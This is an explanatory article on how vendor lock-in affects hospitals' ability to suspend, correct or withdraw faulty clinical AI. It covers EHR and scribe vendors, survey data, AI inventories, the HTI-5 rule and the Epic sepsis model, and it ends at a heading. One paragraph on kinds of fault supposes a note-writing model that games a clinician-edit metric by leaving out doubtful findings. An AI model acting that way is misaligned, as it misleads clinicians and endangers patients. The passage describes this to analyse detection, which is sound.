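# Vendor lock-in and the ability to correct or withdraw unsafe clinical AI

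## What clinical AI is and how a hospital comes to depend on its vendor

Clinical AI is software that uses a learned or statistical model to produce output used in a patient's care, such as a sepsis risk score, a reading of a scan or a draft of a doctor's note. Much of it reaches staff through the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital keeps patient records, places orders and shows alerts. Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer keeps a product it would otherwise drop. Lock-in to most office software costs the customer money, but in a hospital it can also harm patients, because somebody has to stop, change or replace an unsafe tool, and the hospital often does not own the part at fault.

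### Three layers, several owners

Microsoft's note-writing tool, now called Dragon Copilot, shows how the parts fit together. A doctor records the conversation with a patient and gets back a draft note to check and sign. The trade calls such products ambient scribes or ambient documentation. The tool came from Nuance, a speech-recognition company that Microsoft bought for nearly $20 billion. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported that in June 2023 Nuance and Epic, the largest EHR vendor in the United States, announced a version that works inside Epic's record system. That version uses GPT-4, an OpenAI model that Microsoft supplies through its Azure cloud, to draft notes. It went on general sale in January 2024, and the drafts appear in Epic's mobile app. Nuance told Healthcare Dive that more than 150 health systems, hospitals and medical centres were set to deploy it.

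Three layers of software therefore sit between the conversation and the chart. Epic owns the record system, which holds the patient's data and displays the draft. Microsoft owns the tool, which includes the recording, the transcription, the templates, the prompts and the filters that check text on its way in and out. OpenAI owns the general-purpose model that turns the transcript into prose, and many other products run on the same model. The hospital employs the people who sign the note but owns none of these layers, and it may not know exactly which model it is running. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* names the Azure OpenAI service but not the model version, and says that new models go into production once they have done well in A/B tests against the old ones.

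The boundaries between the layers have since shifted. In February 2026 Epic released its own note-writer, AI Charting. MedCity News' *3 Announcements You Don’t Want to Miss from Epic’s Annual Meeting* (2025) reported that Epic planned to use Microsoft's Dragon technology for both the transcription and the writing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems explore Epic’s AI scribe* describes a doctor at Mount Nittany Health who was inclined to switch from Dragon Copilot to Epic's product if the price was acceptable. A hospital that makes this switch changes vendors but may keep some of the same underlying technology and its faults. Epic is also entering the model layer. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain said that Epic is training models on real-world health records. OpenAI has moved in the other direction, towards the hospital, with a new link between ChatGPT for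 Healthcare and Epic's records, which Bruce (2026) covers in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*.

### Four things a hospital can do about a faulty tool

Suspending a tool means temporarily stopping its use while someone examines the fault. The hospital needs access to an off switch and staff who can still do the work unaided, but it doesn't need a second supplier. Correcting a tool means changing it in place to remove the fault, and whether a hospital can do this depends almost entirely on who owns the faulty layer. A hospital can rewrite a template, but it can't rewrite Microsoft's filters, let alone OpenAI's model.

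Withdrawing a tool means ending its use permanently, whether or not another product replaces it. The obstacles are the work that returns to staff and any money the hospital still owes. Lock-in is most severe when a hospital wants to replace a tool with another product, because it has to find, connect and test the new product and train staff to use it while still treating patients. A hospital might well be able to suspend its note-writing tool within hours but need a year to replace it.

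### Switching costs

*Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by the economists Farrell and Klemperer (2006), is the usual economic account of lock-in. It defines a product as having switching costs if buyers will purchase it repeatedly and will find it costly to change sellers. A product also has switching costs if buyers will later need follow-on products, such as service and repair, and would find it costly to get them from anyone but the original supplier. An AI tool that plugs into a hospital's existing record system looks a lot like a follow-on product.

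When switching costs are large, the first purchase in effect commits the buyer to a series of purchases, yet the contract often covers only the present. Sellers therefore compete hard for the first sale and have something close to a monopoly afterwards, a pattern that Farrell and Klemperer call "bargain-then-ripoff". They think the opening discount can make up for the high prices that follow if vendors compete fiercely enough at the start, but that the outcome is usually worse. They also note that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

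Their argument is mostly about prices and needs some adjusting before it applies to safety. If *s* is the full cost of switching and *g* is what the hospital would gain from the rival product, the hospital switches only when *g* > *s*. A newly found fault in the present tool raises *g*, but if the fault is too small to lift *g* above *s*, the hospital keeps using the faulty tool unless the vendor corrects it or the hospital decides to do without it. The hospital bears all of *s*, while much of the harm from the fault falls on patients and counts toward *g* only to the extent that it affects the hospital. An opening discount compensates the hospital but does nothing for a patient affected by the fault three years later.

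Farrell and Klemperer also describe "shopping costs", the trouble of using different suppliers for different goods at the same time. These costs favour firms with a full product line and make entry hard for a firm with one product. Hospital AI fits this description closely. In *Damn it, they’re good*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, quotes an AI administrator at a large health system who would take an Epic tool graded B over a rival's graded A-minus. Wachter hears the phrase "Epic-first" more than any other when he asks organisations where they get their AI. He advises three companies that may compete with Epic, so his account calls for some caution. But in HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026), Kevin Coloton, who runs a company that manages hospital billing, reports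 hearing the same phrase in many of his own conversations. He thinks the attitude is entirely reasonable in organisations that have already spent so much on Epic.

### What the costs consist of

Hospitals face five barriers to switching vendors, and the most visible is technical integration. A tool has to read from the record and write back to it. Epic's own tools do so at the flip of a switch, as Wachter puts it, but a third-party tool, one from any company other than the EHR vendor, needs a connection that somebody must build and maintain. The AI company Qventus surveyed about 60 senior technology leaders for a report of April 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* reports that about half of them spent 11% to 25% of their IT capacity on managing vendors, integrations and implementations, and another 17% spent more. The sample is small, and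 Qventus has an interest in the result. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic's AI agents can now fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' software. This may make outside products easier to use, though hospitals would still depend on Epic for the connection.

Data formats matter because a hospital needs to move the old tool's data to a new one and to find the patients a faulty tool may have harmed. A common standard called FHIR lets different systems exchange health data, and its bulk version exports many patients' records at once. SMART Health IT's *Comments on FDA Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that an institution could use bulk export to retrieve the records of every patient a device was used on, but that this capability is uneven in practice.

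Contract terms can make it hard for a hospital to leave a vendor even when the technology does not. According to Wachter, Epic has begun to sell some of its AI tools as a bundle at a single price. A hospital that drops one of the bundled tools may save nothing, and any rival has to compete with a product that looks free. Contract terms also determine who bears the loss when a tool fails. Microsoft disclaims liability in its whitepaper for any damages from use of Dragon Copilot's output, although a large hospital system may negotiate better terms.

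Staff skills and habits also tie a hospital to its vendor, though less visibly. Dragon Copilot's users write their own templates, save prompts to a library and set a preferred style, and Microsoft recommends regular training. A doctor who has spent a year getting the notes to come out right loses most of that work when switching to another product. Across a few thousand doctors, this loss doesn't appear on any invoice but is considerable.

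The last form is the lack of an alternative supplier, which differs sharply from layer to layer. Hospitals have few record systems to choose from. Epic was the only vendor that large health systems chose, and the number of hospitals affected by a decision to buy a record system fell 40% from the 2024 level, according to figures from the research firm KLAS summarised in Pennic's *KLAS 2026 EHR Market Share Report* (2026). There are many more note-writers. Canada alone has vetted about 20 vendors, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Can AI clinical co-pilots break open Canada's EMR ecosystem?* (2026). Some hospitals can also build their own tools. Michael Hasselberg of Nebraska Medicine says in Axios' *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI* (2026) that this has never been easier for a health system with data scientists and engineers on its staff. Most small hospitals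 have no such staff, and a tool built in-house will often still depend on another organisation's general-purpose model.

### How far US hospitals depend on their EHR vendor

Most counts put Epic's share of American hospitals at a little over two-fifths. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, identified 2,784 Epic hospitals among 6,561 in June 2025, or 42.4%. Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say* gives a newer figure of 43.7% of the acute-care market. Epic's share of beds is higher because its customers tend to be large. It was nearly 55% in 2024, according to KLAS figures cited by MedTech Dive.

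Yang and Graetz also found that 62.6% of the Epic hospitals had adopted an ambient note-writing tool. They used Epic's list of customers for the 12 such tools in its marketplace and counted every hospital in a health system once the system had begun installing one, so the share of hospitals where doctors were using a tool was probably lower. Three products, DAX Copilot (since renamed Dragon Copilot), Abridge and ThinkAndor, made up more than 80% of the installations, so the market was fairly concentrated despite having a dozen sellers.

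For AI of all kinds the best source is Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. Of these hospitals 81% used some AI and 73% used ambient documentation. The survey let hospitals name more than one source for their AI, and most did:

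| Hospitals using | From the EHR vendor | From a third party | Self-developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| Generative AI | 61% | 85% | 29% |
| Any AI | 75% | 88% | 51% |

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein, Apathy and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the 65% of hospitals that used predictive models at the time, 79% used models from their EHR vendor and 59% used models from third parties. These older figures are still cited as a description of hospital AI in general, although they exclude hospitals that didn't use predictive models.

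EHR vendors do not appear to have closed the market to competitors, judging by newer survey data. After adjusting for size, ownership and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that Epic hospitals were about 40 percentage points more likely than others to use their EHR vendor's AI, but not detectably less likely to use a third party's. Reliance on the EHR vendor varied by task. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied on their EHR vendor alone, while 73% of those using it to help read medical images relied entirely on other sources. However, hospitals answered the survey before Epic released its own note-writing tool, and HFMA and Axios have since reported that health systems are reducing their number of outside vendors. The survey also recorded who supplies each tool, but not how hard it would be to leave that supplier or which model the tool runs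 on, so two suppliers listed separately may use the same model.

### Four kinds of fault

Whether a hospital can get a tool corrected depends a good deal on what is wrong with it. The simplest problem is a coding error, such as a note-writing tool that files a draft under the wrong patient. An engineer can enter the same input, reproduce the error and find the faulty code, so one well-documented case may be enough to correct it.

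Dataset shift is a change in patients or practice that makes a model perform worse than it did on the data it was built from. Microsoft lists accents that are poorly represented in its training data as one cause of transcription errors. If a hospital opens a clinic where many patients have such an accent, errors could increase even if no one changed the software. To show this, the hospital has to compare results across groups or over time.

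In the third kind, unfair or wrong design, the software works as its developers intended, but the aim is bad. Suppose a company wants a score for how much care a patient needs, and trains the model to predict how much the patient will cost. People who have trouble getting care cost little, so the score ranks them as healthy. The code and accuracy figures are fine, so a reviewer has to look at the choice of target to find the fault.

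A misaligned model pursues or favours something other than what its developers and users intend. Epic and its customers, for example, track how many changes clinicians make to a draft, as a guard against errors. If a developer also trained a model to keep that number low, the model might learn to produce notes that look finished and leave out the doubtful finding that would have made the doctor stop and edit. The number would look excellent, but the notes would not be as accurate as the developer intended. This is close to bad design, since somebody chose the number, but it differs because the developer meant the number only as a sign of accuracy. Hain similarly treats a clinician who sends every drafted reply to patients unedited as a sign that something is wrong.

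A single case can rarely prove misalignment, because a missing finding looks the same whatever caused it. Suppose an ordinary AI note-writer omits something important in 2% of notes, and a misaligned one does so in 4% of notes on a certain kind of visit. An omission is then twice as likely under misalignment, so finding one raises a reviewer's suspicion from 1% to only about 2%. To tell the two rates apart with the usual statistical confidence, the hospital would have to check about 1,100 notes of that kind and as many others for comparison. Even then, it would not know the cause, since dataset shift could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing misalignment from dataset shift takes experiments on the model or knowledge of how its developers trained it, and the hospital typically has neither.

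### The case for integration

Depending on one large vendor arguably makes patients safer. Microsoft runs Dragon Copilot in the cloud, so it can deliver a corrected model to every customer without any hospital installing anything. Epic collects feedback from its users and plans to keep updating AI Charting in response. A hospital with a dozen small suppliers needs a separate fix from each, and some of those companies may no longer exist. Wachter considers it an advantage of Epic that it is certain to still be in business in five years. He also acknowledges that Epic has had no failure like its early sepsis model since. In the Qventus survey, 66% of the leaders named limited IT resources for handling several AI vendors as an obstacle. Staff who lack time to manage vendors presumably also lack time to check their products.

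The case for central repair is strongest for coding errors, where one hospital's report can lead to a fix everywhere within days, though a bad update can spread just as fast. Central repair helps less with dataset shift, because a change that suits one hospital's patients may make the tool worse for another's. It also happens only if the vendor agrees that there is a fault. If the model were misaligned, the hospital would have to persuade Microsoft with statistical evidence that it probably could not gather alone. Microsoft could then filter the output, refine the model on clinical data or replace it with another. But if the problem lay in how OpenAI had trained the model, a lasting repair would depend on OpenAI, with which the hospital may have no contract.

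## Listing the AI tools in use and who controls them

A hospital has to know that a faulty tool is running before it can stop it or complain to whoever owns the faulty layer. This can be hard, because a lot of clinical AI comes into use without anyone thinking of it as an AI purchase. The usual remedy is an inventory that records what each tool is, who controls it and how staff will work without it.

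### How AI arrives unlisted

DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) covers a July 2026 meeting of about 50 health-system executives, academics and sponsors in Los Angeles. Participants thought their committees handled new AI purchases well but did not see the AI features being switched on in dozens of products already under contract. This can also happen in a record-system upgrade, when the EHR vendor adds a risk score that is on by default and the hospital's analysts first see it as one line in a long set of release notes.

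Hospitals also acquire AI through devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 295 of them that year, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*. A hospital's equipment register will list the scanner but probably not the model inside it. Some of these models are also hard to notice in use. Radiology triage software moves urgent scans to the top of the worklist, so a radiologist may see only the resulting order.

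A tool can also change after the hospital has listed it. Dragon Copilot keeps its name when Microsoft changes the model inside it. Staff bring in their own tools too, and a hospital cannot switch off a website that a doctor opens on a phone. When a moderator at the Los Angeles meeting asked who would be tempted to use their favourite personal AI at work if they could get away with it, almost everybody said they would.

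Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, told the meeting that nearly every product a health system buys will soon contain a model that updates on the vendor's schedule, and that no health system can monitor them all. If McCaney is right, a hospital can't compile a complete inventory. It would do better to start with the tools whose output changes a patient's care and list others, such as payroll software, later.

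### Making the inventory

The hospital's analysts start with the electronic health record (EHR) system, where they pull a list of every active score and alert, and ask the EHR vendor which of them use a model. The purchasing department then writes to the other suppliers, including the makers of scanners, monitors and laboratory machines, to ask whether each product contains a model and whether any update has added one since the purchase. Neither list will be complete, so somebody also has to visit the wards and ask staff which scores, flags and drafts they act on, to find tools that both lists missed.

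Each tool then gets an entry with eight fields. The first three identify the software: the tool and its supplier, the version, and the underlying model. The version field should include the start date and any local settings, because two hospitals on the same version can get very different alerts if they set different thresholds. The model field should name the model's owner, which may not be the supplier.

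The next two fields record where the output appears and which other functions use it. Manuals are a poor guide to either because hospitals build their own reports and rules that use a vendor's score. Analysts can search those rules for the score's name, then blank the score in a test copy of the record system and see which functions stop or malfunction.

The last three fields are for when something goes wrong. They record who can switch the tool off, who holds the logs, and how staff will work while the tool is off (the fallback). The off-switch field should give a role and a night-time phone number, not the name of a department. It is fairly easy to find out who can switch off alerts inside the record. *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide from ONC, the federal office that certifies record software, explains that such software must let a limited set of users, chosen by role, configure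 its decision support. For a third-party tool, the supplier may control the switch, and the hospital's access to logs will depend on its contract.

An entry also needs an owner and a date, and each upgrade, contract renewal or notice of a new model should reopen it.

### A worked entry

Take an invented hospital that admits 50 patients a day and has used its EHR vendor's sepsis alert since January 1, 2024. In June 2026 its entry might look like this:

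| Field | Entry | What a blank costs later |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Sepsis alert from the EHR vendor, on adult wards and in the emergency department | Staff complain about "the sepsis thing" and the IT desk investigates the wrong product |
| Version | 3.2, live since March 14, 2026; alerts at 60 out of 100 | Nobody can tell which patients the faulty version scored |
| Underlying model | Score: the EHR vendor's own model. Sentence explaining the score: another company's general-purpose model | A complaint about false explanations goes to engineers who can only adjust the score |
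| Where the output appears | Pop-up for the nurse, column in the ward list, message to the emergency team's phones | The hospital stops the pop-up and the messages carry on |
| Other functions that read it | Waiting list for intensive-care beds, which ranks patients by score | The waiting list keeps running without the scores |
| Off switch | Pop-up: on-call records analyst. Score: EHR vendor's support line | Staff spend a night looking for someone with the right permissions |
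| Logs | Hospital: alerts and staff responses, for seven years. EHR vendor: inputs and raw scores, for 90 days | The EHR vendor deletes the evidence before anyone asks for it |
| Fallback | Nurses score vital signs by hand every four hours | Staff keep using a suspect alert because they have nothing else |

Suppose the hospital learns on June 14 that version 3.2 has been missing some patients. The version has run for 92 days, so a look-back (a review of past patients to find those the tool may have harmed) has to cover about 4,600 admissions. If nobody recorded when the version changed, the review has to start from January 2024 and cover about 44,750. The EHR vendor could probably supply the date, but the hospital would then be relying on the company at fault to say how far back the problem goes. The vendor has also deleted the raw scores from the first two days of version 3.2, and it will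 delete another day's worth every day until someone asks it to stop.

The waiting list for beds carries a worse hidden risk. Suppose its software reads a missing score as zero. Patients who arrive after the EHR vendor turns off the score would rank below everyone who arrived earlier, however ill they are, and no error message would appear. Suspending the faulty tool would then create a new hazard, which the hospital could have foreseen only from the fifth field.

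### What US hospitals report about their models

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI tools hospitals fail to list, but a federally funded survey gives some indirect evidence. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) pays for a technology supplement to the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. The survey goes to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. In the 2024 round, which ran from April to September, 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals (51%) responded.

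In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier. The 2024 figure is based on the 2,080 hospitals that gave a usable answer. Of those, 1,587 (76%) used predictive AI, so ONC's weighting for hospitals that did not respond presumably accounts for the lower figure. The question covered only models embedded in the EHR or launched from it, which excludes a model that runs inside a scanner without connecting to the record. A model that the chief information officer did not know about would not be counted either.

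The figures on suppliers are easy to misread. ONC writes that 80% of hospitals used predictive AI from their EHR vendor, 52% from a third party and 50% built their own, but the base here is the hospitals that used predictive AI at all. As shares of all hospitals the figures come to roughly 57%, 37% and 36%. Richwine and colleagues' figures for 2025 are newer, but the 2024 survey says more about what hospitals do to check their models:

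| Among hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Evaluated for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after go-live | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last column matters most for an inventory. About a fifth of the people best placed to know could not say whether their hospital had checked any of its models for bias, and only about 5% said it had not. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four, so a shortage of responsible people does not explain this uncertainty. With that many bodies involved, each may assume that another keeps the inventory.

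The survey also relies on hospitals' own reports, and hospitals gave investigators in California less reassuring answers. The state's attorney general began an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals handle racial bias in the decision tools they buy. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), many hospitals reported that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, and said vendors often kept important information behind "proprietary walls". Some of these answers may be several years old, and hospitals may have improved since.

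Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 86% use predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Use also varies by record system, from 90% among customers of the market-leading EHR vendor to 50% among all other hospitals. Independent hospitals therefore have fewer tools to list, but they are also less likely to report checking the ones they have. ONC notes that some of the growth in AI use came from whole hospital systems adopting a tool at once, which suggests that headquarters often makes the decision. A doctor who notices a fault at one hospital in a system may not know who can switch the tool off.

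### The source-attribute rule

From January 2025 a federal rule gave hospitals some of this information without their asking. ONC runs a voluntary certification programme for record software, and nearly all acute care hospitals use certified products. The Federal Register (2025) dates the programme's rules on decision support to 2012, when ONC began to require software to show the source or citation behind an alert. A citation is little use when the alert comes from a model trained on a million records, so ONC wrote a new requirement for what it calls predictive decision support interventions. These are broadly any software that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation to support a decision.

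For each such tool, certified software had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: who built and who paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how its developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People in the field call this set of information a model card or a nutrition label. EHR vendors also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks, including those to safety, fairness and privacy, and keep both the attributes and the risk practices up to date.

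ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that an EHR vendor had to fill in the attributes only for tools it supplied as part of its own product, which left a large gap. Another company's tool counted if the EHR vendor had included it in that product, but not if the hospital had bought it separately, even when the output appeared inside the record. The EHR vendor also decided whether software met the definition, and ONC did not check. Over half of the hospitals with predictive AI had third-party models, and half had models of their own, so many inventories would have had model cards for some tools and none for others.

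Even a full model card would have helped with only the first three of the eight fields. A hospital could learn from it what data the EHR vendor's sepsis model was trained on and when to expect updates, but not that the hospital's own waiting list for beds uses the model's score.

### HTI-5

ONC released its HTI-5 final rule on October 26, 2026, and the rule takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's auditor. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises another seven. The December 2025 proposal would have removed 34. ONC abandoned many of its planned cuts but kept the one that concerned AI.

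Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the requirements removed from the decision-support rules. Paragraphs (iv) and (v) of the criterion required the display of source attributes, and paragraph (vi) required risk management. Section 170.402(b)(4) separately required EHR vendors to keep both up to date. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not the cost of model cards alone.

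The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), gives two general reasons: to reduce the burden on developers, so that they have more time for what hospitals need, and to lower the barriers to certification, so that more companies compete and hospitals have more choice. Anyone worried about lock-in would welcome more competition. A new EHR vendor saves the cost of building screens to display the attributes. But a small company selling a sepsis score to Epic's customers usually had no duty to write a model card, so abolishing that duty does little to help it enter the market.

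ONC argued that hardly anyone used model cards. The California Department of Justice quotes the proposed rule, in which ONC reported no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" who had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. ONC had also seen no research showing that the cards improved hospitals' choice or use of AI, and it thought they held back innovation. EHR vendors complained that other technology companies selling similar AI did not have to provide them. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The EHR Association (2026), the EHR vendors' trade body, said several of the changes would help developers and hospitals but did not mention model cards.

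Most commenters opposed the removal. Several said the cards were intended for the purchasing, compliance and quality teams who compare products and audit them later, rather than for bedside clinicians. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, makes the same point in The Regulatory Review. Without a common minimum, each hospital has to devise its own questions for every algorithm. California adds that if clinicians find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. It also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

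ONC is probably right that clinicians rarely used the model cards at the bedside, and the critics have not shown that hospital committees used them much either. Survey respondents can rate transparency as important without ever using the cards. But ONC allowed very little time for the cards to come into use. In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and EHR vendors to "show me the source attributes!", and within about a year ONC was citing the lack of evidence that anyone had looked. The rule also let a hospital restrict access to a small group of users, so use on the wards would be low even if the cards were working as intended. Neither side has produced a case in which a model card led a hospital to reject, correct or suspend a tool, or a study that looked for such cases and found none.

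Leaving safety to the FDA is the weaker part of ONC's argument, because many decision-support tools inside the record fall outside the FDA's review of devices. The anti-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act does apply to them, but it requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify which of the tools it uses take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. The rule probably covers most clinical risk scores because they use age. From December 28, a US hospital will still have this duty, but certification will no longer require its EHR vendor to disclose which tools use a patient's age. A hospital that wants this information in writing will have to ask for it in the contract.

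## Noticing a fault and deciding whether to suspend the tool

An inventory lists where a tool runs and who can switch it off, but someone still has to notice when the tool goes wrong. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis alert built into Epic's record system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. Outside researchers have tested the model many times, one hospital switched off its alerts during a pandemic, and Epic has since released a second version.

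### Hundreds of hospitals before an outside test

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The fairly simple model combines items from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. By June 2021, Epic counted 170 customers using the model, with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model was already this widely used when researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation.

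The study compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, which means that the model would score a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis above one who did not about 63% of the time. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic's own documents reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

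The other measures depend on the alert threshold, which Michigan had set at 6. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients whom the model flagged, was 33%. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it did not flag, was 83%. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was 12%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who did not have sepsis, was 95%, but a model that never sent an alert would have scored 93%, because 93% of the patients had no sepsis.

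At these rates, 1,000 admissions with 70 cases of sepsis would produce 180 to 190 alerts, about 23 of them for patients with sepsis. The model would miss the other 47 cases. The figure of 23 overstates the model's value, because doctors had already begun to treat most of those patients. Across the whole study, the alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is about five in every 1,000 admissions, or 38 alerts for each patient whom staff might otherwise have treated late.

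### Epic's reply

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model and had used a low threshold. It said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, but a higher one would be better for ward doctors and nurses. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at each hospital could see the full formula and its inputs.

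Epic's objection to the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself suggested, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed even more sepsis cases. A later study did use a higher one and found that the alerts came late. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Epic's answer that most of its customers set their thresholds several points lower. Both replies may be correct, but no threshold will work well if the model ranks patients poorly.

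The points about tuning and about what counts as sepsis are stronger. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. In effect, the company had trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

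### A model that partly echoed the doctors

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of that choice. It tested version 1 of the sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays three times, using less of each stay each time. The AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, and 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, using only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

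Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the study, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data reflect clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. An alert triggered this way looks accurate in a retrospective test but gives the doctor no new information.

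The model's reliance on what doctors had done probably doesn't explain the whole drop in its AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Patient records contain less data early in a stay. If the comparison is fair, this lack of data may account for more than half of the first model's drop, and its reliance on doctors' actions for the rest.

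### The same model in a trial

A weak model can still help patients. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) describes a randomised trial of version 1 of the model, which MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran in an emergency department from August to December 2019. Staff saw the alerts for 285 patients, and the hospital silenced them for 313. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Epic (2021) added that the alerts had not led to more overdoses of antibiotics or fluids.

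Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, said that Michigan had asked how well the model performs, while MetroHealth had asked whether doctors do better with it. The second question is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to switch a tool off. But the trial covered one emergency department, and part of the benefit may have come from the way MetroHealth's pharmacists used the alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two Houston emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that version 1 also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. A hospital could not have known from MetroHealth's or Michigan's results how well the model was working for its own patients.

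### How Michigan paused the alerts

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission and more than a year before the validation was published. Nurses were the first to notice the problem, and Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, quotes Singh as saying that they reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". Singh also headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, which governs its clinical AI. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that this committee decided to pause the alerts.

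Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the week that began 21 days before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week that began 21 days after it:

| 24 hospitals together | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
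| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

The share began to climb in the second week after the first case, so Michigan seems to have acted within about two weeks of the rise starting. It apparently stopped only the alerts and kept the scores running in the background, since Kamran and colleagues had access to Michigan scores up to December 2020. This is a good way to suspend a tool because it spares staff the interruptions while the hospital still collects the data it needs to find out what went wrong.

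Michigan's experience shows that a hospital can stop an embedded tool quickly when it controls the alert and has a committee with the authority to decide. But few hospitals have a committee whose chair studies the model professionally. Elsewhere, doctors learned to ignore the alerts or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. If everyone ignores an alert, the tool is in effect suspended, but nobody made that decision, so no fallback is in place.

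The nurses also noticed only the false alarms, not the missed cases. A false alarm interrupts somebody, whereas a missed case looks like an ordinary patient who got worse. In 2019 the model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the alerts stayed on. The pause was also temporary. All four hospital systems in a later study, including Michigan, used version 1 for live alerts until they adopted version 2, which Michigan did in November 2024. Michigan must therefore have switched version 1 back on at some point, and it was still using the model months after its own researchers had published the AUC of 0.47.

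### Was it dataset shift?

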